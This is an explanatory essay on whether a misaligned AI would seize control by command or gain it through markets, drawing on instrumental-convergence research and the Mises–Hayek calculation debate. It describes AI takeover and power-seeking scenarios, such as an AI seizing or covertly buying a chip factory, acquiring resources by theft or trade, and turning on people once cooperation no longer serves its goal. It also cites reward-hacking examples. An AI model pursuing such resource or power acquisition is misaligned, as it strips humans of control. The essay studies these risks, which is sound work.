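# Would a misaligned AI seize control through markets rather than command?

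## Two ways an AI could gain control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over society that people cannot reverse. In the familiar version, the system takes control by force. It breaks into computers, disables anyone who might switch it off, and gives orders that nobody can refuse. An AI could also gain control through ownership. If it earned enough money, it could buy companies, lend to governments and pay people to do what it needed, and it might only ever give orders to people who had agreed to take them.

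The difference matters because of an old argument, made by Friedrich Hayek among others, that no central planner can run an economy well. The knowledge needed to run it is scattered among many people, and no single mind can gather it. If this is also true of machines, an AI that seized the whole economy couldn't run it well. But the argument may imply only that a competent AI would leave markets running and buy what it wanted.

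### What makes an AI misaligned

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists several other definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung asks whether the system's goals match the ones its designers wanted it to have. The choice between these definitions matters little here, but the degree of misalignment matters a lot. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Read literally, all three definitions might cover this system, though it is no cause for worry. The definition used here includes "would not accept" to exclude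 such minor cases.

Training can teach an AI system to do things its developers didn't want. Developers often reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can score well on that measure without doing what they intended. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to seek the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it ignored the chests.

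Thorstad, who recounts both cases, grants that such cases happen but doubts that they scale up to an AI willing to push humanity aside. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, and language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a capable AI to take every instruction too literally, but it is much weaker evidence of how an AI would act. A system can answer an ethics question correctly and still act otherwise on a long task that nobody is checking.

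### Why so many goals call for resources

A misaligned AI's goal could be almost anything, but *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that some of its behaviour is still predictable, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives". These are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and one of them is a tendency to acquire resources.

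Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. The goal doesn't limit how the robot gets the money, so robbing a bank is as good as earning it if the robbery is as likely to work. Omohundro wrote that systems in general will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument, if it works, shows that the robot needs resources, but not that it would prefer trade to the other methods. Its choice would depend on how many resources each method would use and how likely each is to succeed.

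Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the observation into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind.

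A modest goal wouldn't necessarily limit how many resources an AI seeks. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then spend more resources checking and rechecking that there really are 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom qualified this argument in a way that bears on markets. Agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways that Bostrom said were not yet fully understood.

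Critics mostly attack the inference that an AI will seize resources because they would help it. Thorstad, for example, has many goals that money would serve, but also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. People who want money ordinarily work for a salary. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of AIs would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory and finds partial support for it. Even agents with randomly selected desires would lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping the desires they have.

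*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a limited but precise defence of the thesis. It models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives the agent a set of probabilities over the final outcomes, which decision theorists call a lottery. On the paper's simplest definition of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. If the agent's preferences are drawn at random, to represent total ignorance about its goals, it is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the weaker one.

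This ranks only some pairs of positions, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all of them would hold for every agent. The proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are ten. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except a single disaster should prefer A, because A rules out the disaster while B leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should prefer B, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Predicting which position an agent would pick therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

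Seizing something instead of trading for it could bring an AI far more control, but could also get it shut down. Today's economy has many powerful actors, and Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts rather little about agents in such a world, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous. It predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining that power.

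Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power once they want different things and won't give way. A voluntary sale falls somewhere in between, because the buyer gains power over the thing sold but the seller agreed to it.

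### Seizing a chip factory, or buying one

Official documents tend to speak of "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) drew on over 100 experts, and its advisory panel included nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. As summarised by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report describes loss of control as a hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining that control can be expensive or even impossible. A rogue program loose on the internet would qualify even if it wasn't in charge of anything. In a takeover, the AI directs society and people can't undo it. An AI that owned a tenth of the world's companies would be very rich, but it would not have taken over if governments could still tax it, sue it or switch it off.

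Control by command means directing people and resources with orders backed by force or authority, as when an army occupies a port or a ministry assigns steel to a shipyard. Control through markets means directing them by buying, owning, lending, contracting and hiring.

An AI that wanted more chips, so that it could run more copies of itself, could order a chip factory seized. That would take soldiers, robots or an official whom the guards obey, and it would secure only the building and its machines. Production also depends on engineers who know why a particular machine drifts on humid days, suppliers of very pure chemicals, spare parts from abroad and steady electricity. The AI would have to order the engineers and suppliers to keep working, check their work, and deal with those who fled, stalled or secretly sabotaged the line. The seizure would also be obvious to everyone outside.

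Alternatively, the AI could buy the factory through a company it controls, by offering the shareholders more than they think their shares are worth. It could then give the staff a raise to stay on and keep paying the suppliers, so that the chemicals still arrive. The AI wouldn't need to be told how to handle humid days, because the engineers would still be there to fix the machine.

But buying a factory makes the AI dependent on others. It needs money, willing sellers, and courts and police who recognize the company's title to the factory. A government that found out the AI was behind the purchase could block the sale or seize the factory.

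### Firms already do both

The contrast between markets and command is less sharp than it looks in the factory example, for reasons the economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists described an economy in which prices direct workers and materials to wherever they fetch more. Yet a workman who moves from one department of a firm to another does so because someone orders him to. Coase thought this planning inside firms was akin to what people normally call economic planning, and he asked why it exists at all if prices can coordinate production.

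Coase's answer was that using the market costs something. Somebody has to discover what the relevant prices are, and somebody has to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves on negotiation, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what the work will call for a year from now, so the contract leaves the details open and the buyer fills them in later. Employment is the main example. For a wage, the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions "within certain limits". (With no limits it would be voluntary slavery, Coase noted, citing a legal authority who held such a contract void.)

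Coase also explained why there isn't one enormous firm. He thought that as a firm grows, its organising costs rise and its head makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Some workers and suppliers may also charge a large firm more than a small one. So a firm expands until bringing one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Better management lets firms grow larger. The telephone makes both managing and trading cheaper, so it leads to larger firms only if it reduces the cost of managing more. AI could also reduce both costs, because it could supervise a vast organisation or negotiate a million small contracts. Coase's argument doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

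On Coase's account, the AI that bought the chip factory gains command through the purchase and can then tell the engineers which chips to make. This still counts as control through markets, because the AI's authority comes from contracts that the engineers signed and can end. Coase draws this distinction in a footnote, where he says that planners impose economic planning on industry, while firms arise voluntarily because they organise production more efficiently.

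The market also acts as a check on a firm. If a manager's directions cost more than buying on the open market, the firm can always go back to buying there. An AI that commanded an entire economy would have no outside market to go back to or compare itself with.

### The singleton

In the classic picture, an AI takeover ends in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. An AI could become a singleton by gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to stop anyone else from catching up. Good enough surveillance might then make its control permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some singleton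 will eventually form, though it need not be a machine or a tyranny and could be a democratic world republic.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, so it need not be a central planner for the whole planet. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and letting markets continue. Hayek's argument against planning production centrally has much less force against a ruler that taxes a working market economy and forbids a handful of things. An AI might also govern differently from how it gained control. For example, it might buy its way to power and then start giving orders, or seize power by force and then trade.

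This raises three separate questions. Could an AI run an economy by command, or would it hit the limits that Hayek saw for human planners? Would a misaligned AI choose to trade, and keep trading once it was strong enough to take what it wanted? (Bostrom expected an AI with an alien goal to turn on people as soon as that served the goal better than cooperating.) And would trading give it control that people can't reverse, or only wealth that a government can still confiscate? The last question arises even if no AI is trying to take over, because people might hand over so much work and so many decisions to AIs that they lose their influence step by step, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

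## Why Mises and Hayek thought no single mind could plan an economy

The argument that nobody can run a whole economy by command dates from the years after the First World War. Socialist parties had recently gained power in Russia, Hungary, Germany and Austria, and some planned to nationalise industry. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned all the factories would decide how to use them. His answer began the socialist calculation debate, in which Friedrich Hayek took his side and the Polish economist Oskar Lange defended planning. The debate has recently resumed over AI.

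Mises thought a planner would lack prices, while Hayek thought it would lack knowledge. People often treat these as a single argument, but a very capable AI might get around one problem and not the other.

### Without owners there are no prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a society where the community owns all the means of production, such as land, mines and machines. People can still trade consumer goods. The state hands out coupons, beer drinkers swap their soft drinks for more beer, and perhaps one cigar comes to trade for five cigarettes. The state can therefore find out roughly what people want. It can also tell without calculation that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. It runs into difficulty when it has to choose how to make the wine.

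That choice involves capital goods, the things people use to produce other things. Since the community owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Mises gives the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machines that could be used elsewhere. In a market economy, the builder adds up the costs and savings in money. Without prices, the planner has only quantities such as hours and tonnes, and no common unit for comparing the costs with the savings. The state can still order the railway, but Mises thought the decision would rest at best on "vague estimates".

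Many socialists proposed counting hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make. The first uses two units of a raw material, which take an hour each to produce, and eight hours of other work. The second uses one unit of the material and nine hours of other work. Counting hours values the two products equally, but if the material is scarce, society gives up more to make the first.

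Mises also considered letting state enterprises trade with one another. When the coal syndicate supplies the iron syndicate, he argued, a real price can form only if each owns its plant, and then the system is no longer socialist. Accounting works inside a big capitalist firm because the firm can use prices from the outside market, the same check that Coase described.

Part of this argument is about the limits of human intelligence. Mises wrote that one man's mind, "be it ever so cunning", is too weak to judge the importance of countless capital goods without some system of computation. A machine might not have this limit, but the argument about ownership is harder for it to escape. Mises thought prices come from deals between owners who each stand to lose if they judge badly, and a planner that owns everything has no other owner to trade with, however intelligent it is.

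Still, Mises conceded that a planner might work out the value of a machine by asking what society would lose without it, though the planner couldn't turn this value into a money price. This concession weakens the claim that planning without prices is impossible. Linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources, values inputs in much the same way. If taking away one tractor would shrink the harvest by 300 sacks, the tractor is worth 300 sacks, and the planner can value a tonne of fertiliser in sacks too. Economists call such values shadow prices. They provide the common unit that Mises said was missing, but only to a planner who already knows what every input can do and how much every product matters, which Hayek argued no planner will know.

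### Lange's planning board

In 1936 and 1937, Lange answered Mises by arguing that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board starts with any prices it likes and tells the managers of state factories to treat them as given, produce as cheaply as they can, and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of steel, for example, if there is a shortage and lowers it if there is a surplus.

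For decades, many economists thought Lange had won. One of them was the American socialist Robert Heilbroner, who wrote in 1990, as communism was collapsing in Europe, that Mises had been right after all. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), open their history with this admission and then describe how the consensus behind it has faded. The Soviet collapse is good evidence against running an economy by orders and quotas, but it is weaker evidence against Lange, because Soviet planners mostly didn't use his scheme. It also can't show which of the planners' many problems did the most damage. (Mises himself wrote in 1920 that the chaos in Russia and Hungary proved nothing about calculation.)

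In his 1940 reply to Lange, Hayek asked what would motivate the managers and what would stop them cheating. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, the state would need inspectors to work out the cost of every method the manager hadn't chosen. Hayek granted that trial and error might get close to the right prices if conditions hardly changed, but conditions change all the time, and prices set from above would adjust more slowly than prices agreed between buyers and sellers.

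Lange promised to answer that autumn. According to Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, he didn't do so for a quarter of a century, perhaps because his views were moving toward a mixed economy with working markets. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his task had become much simpler and asked, "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second, without the slow swings of a real market, which he called a computing device of the pre-electronic age. Hayek's *Socialist Calculation* (1940) had already listed the idea of planners calculating values among the closed chapters of the debate.

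Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the actual market for consumer goods would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. But he took the equations for granted. Somebody has to find out how much coal a particular furnace burns and what a particular factory would do with less tin, and his essay doesn't explain how the planner would get this information. Israel Kirzner, a later economist of Mises's school, thought Lange saw the market as a set of prices at which supply equals demand, and missed the process by which people arrive at those prices. Kirzner admits that Mises's early writing didn't stress this process either.

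### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, began by conceding to people like Lange that if we had all the relevant information about resources, methods and preferences, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". He even thought it "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all this information to reach the same solution as a market. That mind would need to attach a number to each scarce resource, much like a shadow price. Hayek's objection was that a planner never has the facts needed for this calculation, whereas Mises argued that a planner might know exactly which goods people need most and still be unable to calculate.

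Hayek thought the main obstacle to central planning was getting knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week or what spare stock is available when a delivery fails. A shipper uses this kind of knowledge to make a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. It is as useful as knowing a better technique, but harder for a government to collect than scientific knowledge, for which it could perhaps assemble the best experts. Because circumstances change daily and usually only the people nearby know them, Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

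But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the world. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes, or somebody discovers a profitable new use for tin. Either way, there is less tin for everyone else, and those who use it should use less. They don't need to know which happened.

For example, tin might cost $10 a kilo when the mine closes. A cannery would find it worthwhile to switch to glass jars if tin rose above $12. An electronics factory has no good substitute for its tin solder and would pay up to $40. As buyers compete for the remaining tin, the price rises to $15, so the cannery switches to glass and the factory keeps buying tin. The cannery's demand then makes glass more expensive, so some other users of glass look for alternatives, and the effects spread to people who have never thought about tin.

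A planning board could have ordered the same switch only if it knew what alternatives to tin the cannery, the factory and every other user had. In the market, the cannery's owner just compared the price of tin with the cost of jars. By refusing to pay $15, the owner also revealed something about the cannery's alternatives. This is an example of elicitation, getting others to reveal what they know or want.

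Hayek argued that prices, though they adjust imperfectly, get tens of thousands of people to move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to. He also argued that nobody had yet designed another system that would do this while leaving people as free to choose their work and use what they know.

### Four claims that people often run together

The claim that no planner could know enough to run an economy can refer to at least four problems, and greater intelligence would help a planner with some of them much more than others.

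The claim that no single mind could plan an economy could mean that there is too much data. Soviet officials had to set some 22 million prices, according to Yuri Maltsev, a Soviet economist who wrote a foreword to Mises's essay. Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that even computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully checked plan for the following year. Lange answered this version of the claim in 1967, and faster computers and better algorithms directly weaken it. If the amount of data were the only problem, a capable AI would have a good chance of solving it.

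It could also mean that people can't put what they know into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they stay upright. Hayek made a similar point in 1952, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022). He wrote that no one can state a merchant's special knowledge as general propositions or acquire it once and for all.

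But a machine may still be able to learn knowledge that nobody can state. Polanyi held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), which recounts this example, replies that driving is easier than understanding people. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She has dealt with local people for years and has her own reputation at stake, and the essay holds that more processing power can't make up for the lack of these. The reply isn't very convincing, because an AI wouldn't need to see the meeting as she does if it could predict as well as she can which borrowers will repay. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could capture much tacit knowledge.

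Hayek also argued in 1945 that statistics lose details because compiling them means lumping unlike things together. A farmer can easily say that the southeast corner of a field drains badly, but that fact disappears when an official adds the field to a table of average yields. A planner who could store and use every farmer's remark wouldn't need the averages.

A third problem is that people may have no reason to reveal what they know. Suppose a factory manager knows that the plant could make a fifth more than it does. Any computer could process that fact, but if the manager reports it, the planner will probably raise the factory's target, so the manager keeps quiet. An owner in a competitive market has a reason to use the spare capacity, because it brings in money, and rivals and customers can then see the result. Hayek wrote that we can use such knowledge only if its holder makes the decisions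 or actively cooperates. Mises added that a salaried manager who owns nothing can share in the gains but bears only moral responsibility for losses. A planner could catch some lies by comparing reports, electricity use and deliveries. It could also pay people for honest answers, but it would then be using an incentive much like the market's.

Finally, the knowledge a planner needs may not exist yet. Kirzner came close to this point with a story about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child. She then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't noticed what she could do with them. Kirzner called such noticing alertness, and thought successful entrepreneurs have it. Hayek had already gone further in 1968, when he argued that competition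 creates new knowledge. Until somebody tries to sell a product at a certain price, there may be no fact about whether people will buy it.

The Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No one could have learned from the public beforehand that it wanted a Walkman, because people came to want one partly by seeing and using it. Lange similarly observed in 1967 that the television industry created the demand for television sets. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that planners should take long-term investment out of the market, because today's prices reflect only today's conditions.

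### Why more intelligence might not help

Present-day defenders of Mises and Hayek mostly rely on this last claim. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computing can't replace the discovery that happens when people compete in a market. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, grants that AI is very good at collecting and processing information, but distinguishes information from knowledge. Davidson takes the distinction from Boettke, who defines information as the stock of what people already know and knowledge as the flow of new discoveries, which people make only because of the situations they act in. The economist Lynne Kiesling similarly writes, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, that AI can't perform economic calculation without human input. Karadimas (2023) puts more weight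 on existing local knowledge, and argues that even advanced AI with huge datasets can't reach much of what individuals know about their own preferences and circumstances.

Their strongest argument that intelligence doesn't help is that a planner who abolishes the market also abolishes the source of its data. An AI could learn a great deal about tin by watching people trade it. Once the AI replaces the traders, nobody makes new offers, and its information about what tin is worth to each user starts to go out of date. A smarter AI would learn more from the old records but couldn't update them. Martinelli (2024) makes this point about people in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, arguing that entrepreneurs drive the market's allocation of resources, that eliminating the market eliminates them, and that neither AI nor careful social planning can recreate them.

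This is a good argument against a planner that only calculates, but it is less clear that it works against one that experiments. A planning board could have made a few thousand Walkmans, put them in shops and watched what happened, since Mises's socialist state has a market for consumer goods. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody first has to think the Walkman worth trying. Morita launched it against the objections of the rest of his company, and in an economy with many independent owners, an idea needs only one of them to back it. A single planner that trusted the surveys would have stopped it everywhere. This is a strong case for having many independent judges who bear the losses from their mistakes, but it doesn't show whether those judges have to be human or own property.

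Some of the confidence in these writings also depends on assumptions about AI's abilities. Davidson wrote in early 2024 that all existing AI was narrow, meaning built for specific tasks, and that general AI remained theoretical. AI agents now carry out long and varied tasks, so the case shouldn't rest on AI being unable to handle new situations. The points about incentives and missing markets don't depend on what AI can do and have held up better.

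### What the argument rules out

If the argument is sound, no planner, human or machine, can abolish private trade in capital goods throughout a large and changing economy and still use resources as well as the market did. Mises went further, calling socialism "the abolition of rational economy". Hayek's version compares two systems and is easier to defend.

Mises expected factories in a planned economy to keep running, but wastefully, and wrote that his conclusion was no argument against socialism for anyone willing to accept fewer goods. He also made exceptions for a household small enough for one person to oversee and for an economy in which nothing ever changes, though he thought no such economy could exist. Hayek likewise thought that economic problems arise only because things change.

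Large organisations can plan internally as long as they operate within a market. Mises said this of nationalised firms in a capitalist country, which can copy private firms' improvements and calculate with market prices. Davidson says the same of companies that use AI. The economist Murray Rothbard argued that a single private owner of everything would have no such market and would be no more able to calculate than a planning board.

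Both economists also had in mind a planner trying to give people what they want. Hayek described the problem as serving ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". A planner with its own goal, such as making as many computer chips as possible, would not need to know what consumers want. It would still have to find out what the mines, machines and workers could do, and get the workers to tell it.

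The argument also doesn't limit how well an AI could do as a buyer or seller. Davidson calls AI an "ex-ante, non-market mechanism", something that works out an answer before any trading takes place. That describes a planning board's computer, but not an AI agent that makes offers, loses money on bad ones and sees which ones people accept. Such an agent would use the price of tin the same way the cannery's owner does.

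## The case that AI could centralise dispersed knowledge

Hayek thought the person on the spot should decide because that person knew things nobody else could find out. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do and make that knowledge available to a head office. They conclude that ownership and decisions would become much more centralised, and support this with a mathematical model of why it matters who owns what.

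### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, for example two café managers and the company whose brand they use. Either the managers or headquarters can own the cafés' assets, such as the premises and ovens.

The three parties first agree on who will own what. Each then decides how much to invest in the business. For example, a manager might spend evenings learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can require this effort, because nobody can spell out in advance what it would involve. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties divide it.

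The parties divide their joint gain by the Shapley value, under which each party receives the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager who owns a café gets a larger share because he or she could run it alone if talks with headquarters failed. Each party bears the full cost of its own effort but gets only part of the gain, so they all tend to invest too little. The best ownership arrangement is the one that most reduces this underinvestment.

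Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume, with Hayek, that nobody can transfer a manager's local knowledge, and that a café is useless without it. If headquarters owned both cafés, it still couldn't earn anything from them without their managers, so owning them would give it no extra reason to invest. The managers would lose their fallback and put in less effort. The paper's Proposition 2 is that local ownership is then always better for headquarters and the two managers taken together.

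Now suppose that AI can record the managers' knowledge, so that headquarters can own the cafés and the knowledge together. The outcome depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. By Proposition 1, central ownership is better if

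λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for instance, the threshold is 1.6. To see why, suppose an extra evening of effort is worth $60 to a manager and headquarters working together with one café. The manager alone could get $12 from it. In the Shapley formula for this model, what a manager adds to a partnership with headquarters counts for a sixth, and what the manager can do alone counts for half. A manager who owns the café therefore gets $10 plus $6, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager gets nothing from working alone, but the effort is now worth λ times $60 to the partnership, and a sixth of that is λ times $10. This is more than $16 if λ is above 1.6. (The manager also gets a third of what the effort adds when all three work together, but that is the same under both arrangements.)

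The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ were 1.5, the managers would have slightly less reason to make an effort under central ownership ($15 instead of $16). But headquarters would have more reason to invest, because it would own both cafés. If its investments mattered enough, central ownership could still be better overall.

AI could also let headquarters handle more information. Proposition 3 extends the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then better if λ exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can process ten cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can process all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this depends on a strong simplification, which is that coordinating 100 cafés multiplies the value of effort by the same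 factor as coordinating two.

Some companies centralised local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell stores when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

### From a café chain to an economy

AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas like marketing and supply chains, while local branches follow a manual. A café owner with a capable AI might forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and so have no need to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise this possibility, but think central ownership will still be more attractive where the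 gains from coordination are large.

Goldfarb is also unsure that this model supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. In the model, the value of the cafés' output is given, so nobody has to discover it. Mrs. Fields also had market prices for flour and butter. On Mises's argument, a chain that owned every farm, mill and shop would have no such prices.

The model also doesn't describe seizure, because the parties choose the ownership arrangement together and managers who own nothing still get paid for what they add. Neither proposition covers an AI taking the cafés by force, in which case the managers might expect no share of the gains and make no effort. If anything, the model suggests a reason to trade, because when central ownership makes the cafés more valuable, headquarters can offer the managers a price that leaves everyone better off.

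A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay against central planning argues that AI could make an economy much more centralised without anyone planning all of it. The reader compares an ant colony with a human body. Ants and cells both do most of their work locally, but a body handles information in a far more centralised way. The reader also doubts the essay's claim that AI falters at social reasoning, because predictions of that kind have fared poorly over the past decade.

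Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, because machines may do badly in rare situations with little data and the law may require a human to decide. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though local decision-making may have an advantage in turbulent times.

### Computing a plan and eliciting the facts

A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes between how markets elicit information about what people want and would do at different prices, and how they compute the result of everyone acting at once. Even if you knew everyone's preferences perfectly, including your own, you would still have to work out how they interact before you knew whether you'd be driving for Uber at seven tonight.

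The commenter expects a superintelligent AI to be good at computing with information but perhaps much worse at eliciting it from people. A capable AI could work out how much wood and labour goes into a table without asking a carpenter. It would find it harder to learn the lowest wage the carpenter would accept for working on a Sunday. The AI would have to predict this from outside, and a carpenter who knows that the answer will determine the wage has a reason to exaggerate. An AI might one day be able to get the answer by examining the carpenter's brain, but the commenter worries that this could kill the person whose work it wanted.

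Martinelli similarly distinguishes collecting economic knowledge from computing with it. In one example, Sarah needs a car to get to work, and the local mechanic would give her a discount because he is her uncle. An AI with access to the family's messages might guess this. But the uncle may never have thought about a discount, and he might give one only if Sarah herself asks.

The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek, arguing that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same challenge (quoted by the Cafe Hayek blogger DBx, 2026). AI seems able to overcome much of this, since sensors and sales records can track local and fleeting facts as they change, but people may still keep private knowledge to themselves.

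The Cosmos Institute adds that people decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting about a loan but not the handshake, and an AI that learned from the bank's files would miss whatever the bank left out. This is a good reason to distrust existing records, but a bank could also record more, for example by filming its meetings.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

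In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) used a computer simulation to compare a planner with two kinds of market. (Polycentric means having many centres of decision.) Each simulated world had 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms.

The planner has to account for industries using one another's products. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and that mining a tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 95 tonnes of steel to consumers, the economy has to make 100 tonnes, because making 100 tonnes takes 50 tonnes of coal, and mining that coal uses the other five tonnes of steel. The planner solved this problem for all 150 industries at once, using demand estimates that were about 3% off on average.

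In the ordinary market, firms produced more when they expected higher margins, and prices rose when demand exceeded supply. A "meta-market" had smoother prices and more backup supply. Fernández Salguero scored all three systems on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, poor quality and environmental damage, and combined the scores using many sets of weights.

| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
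|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| A later check on 100 worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner outperformed both the market and the meta-market in every world. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8% of demand for essential goods unmet, compared with 78% in the market and 67% in the meta-market. A program searched for disruptions that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market but found none, though it made only 18 attempts in each of five worlds.

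Fernández Salguero doesn't conclude that planning is better, because the simulation favoured the planner in several ways. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firms, and none could enter. Only the planner had a rule for putting essential goods first. The program also fixed the planner's score for violating people's rights at zero. Most importantly for Hayek's argument, the planner received an accurate table of what every industry needed from every other, which somebody would have to compile in a real economy.

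The test is better evidence that the arithmetic is easy. A separate run solved the production equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, so the number of arithmetic steps no longer grows with the number of digits in the figures. But *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that such problems could already be solved efficiently. The new algorithm therefore doesn't help planners much, since they would still have to find the figures.

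Fernández Salguero also tested whether users could gain by lying. In this part of the simulation, 1,500 users reported how much they needed, and the planner divided supplies in proportion to those reports. Users who overstated their needs by 15% to 140% were worse off on average, because the planner penalised reports that were far from its own estimates. It caught 91% of the lies. But it could do this only because it already had a fairly good independent estimate of each user's needs, which is most of the information a planner has to get from users. All the users also lied at once, so much of the exaggeration cancelled out.

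### Parson's Max

*Max*, a thought experiment by Parson (2020), describes an imaginary AI called Max that has unlimited computing power and runs the economy for human benefit. Parson doesn't assume that Max has unlimited data, and calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link". People still decide what to buy, partly because Max may have no other way to learn what they want.

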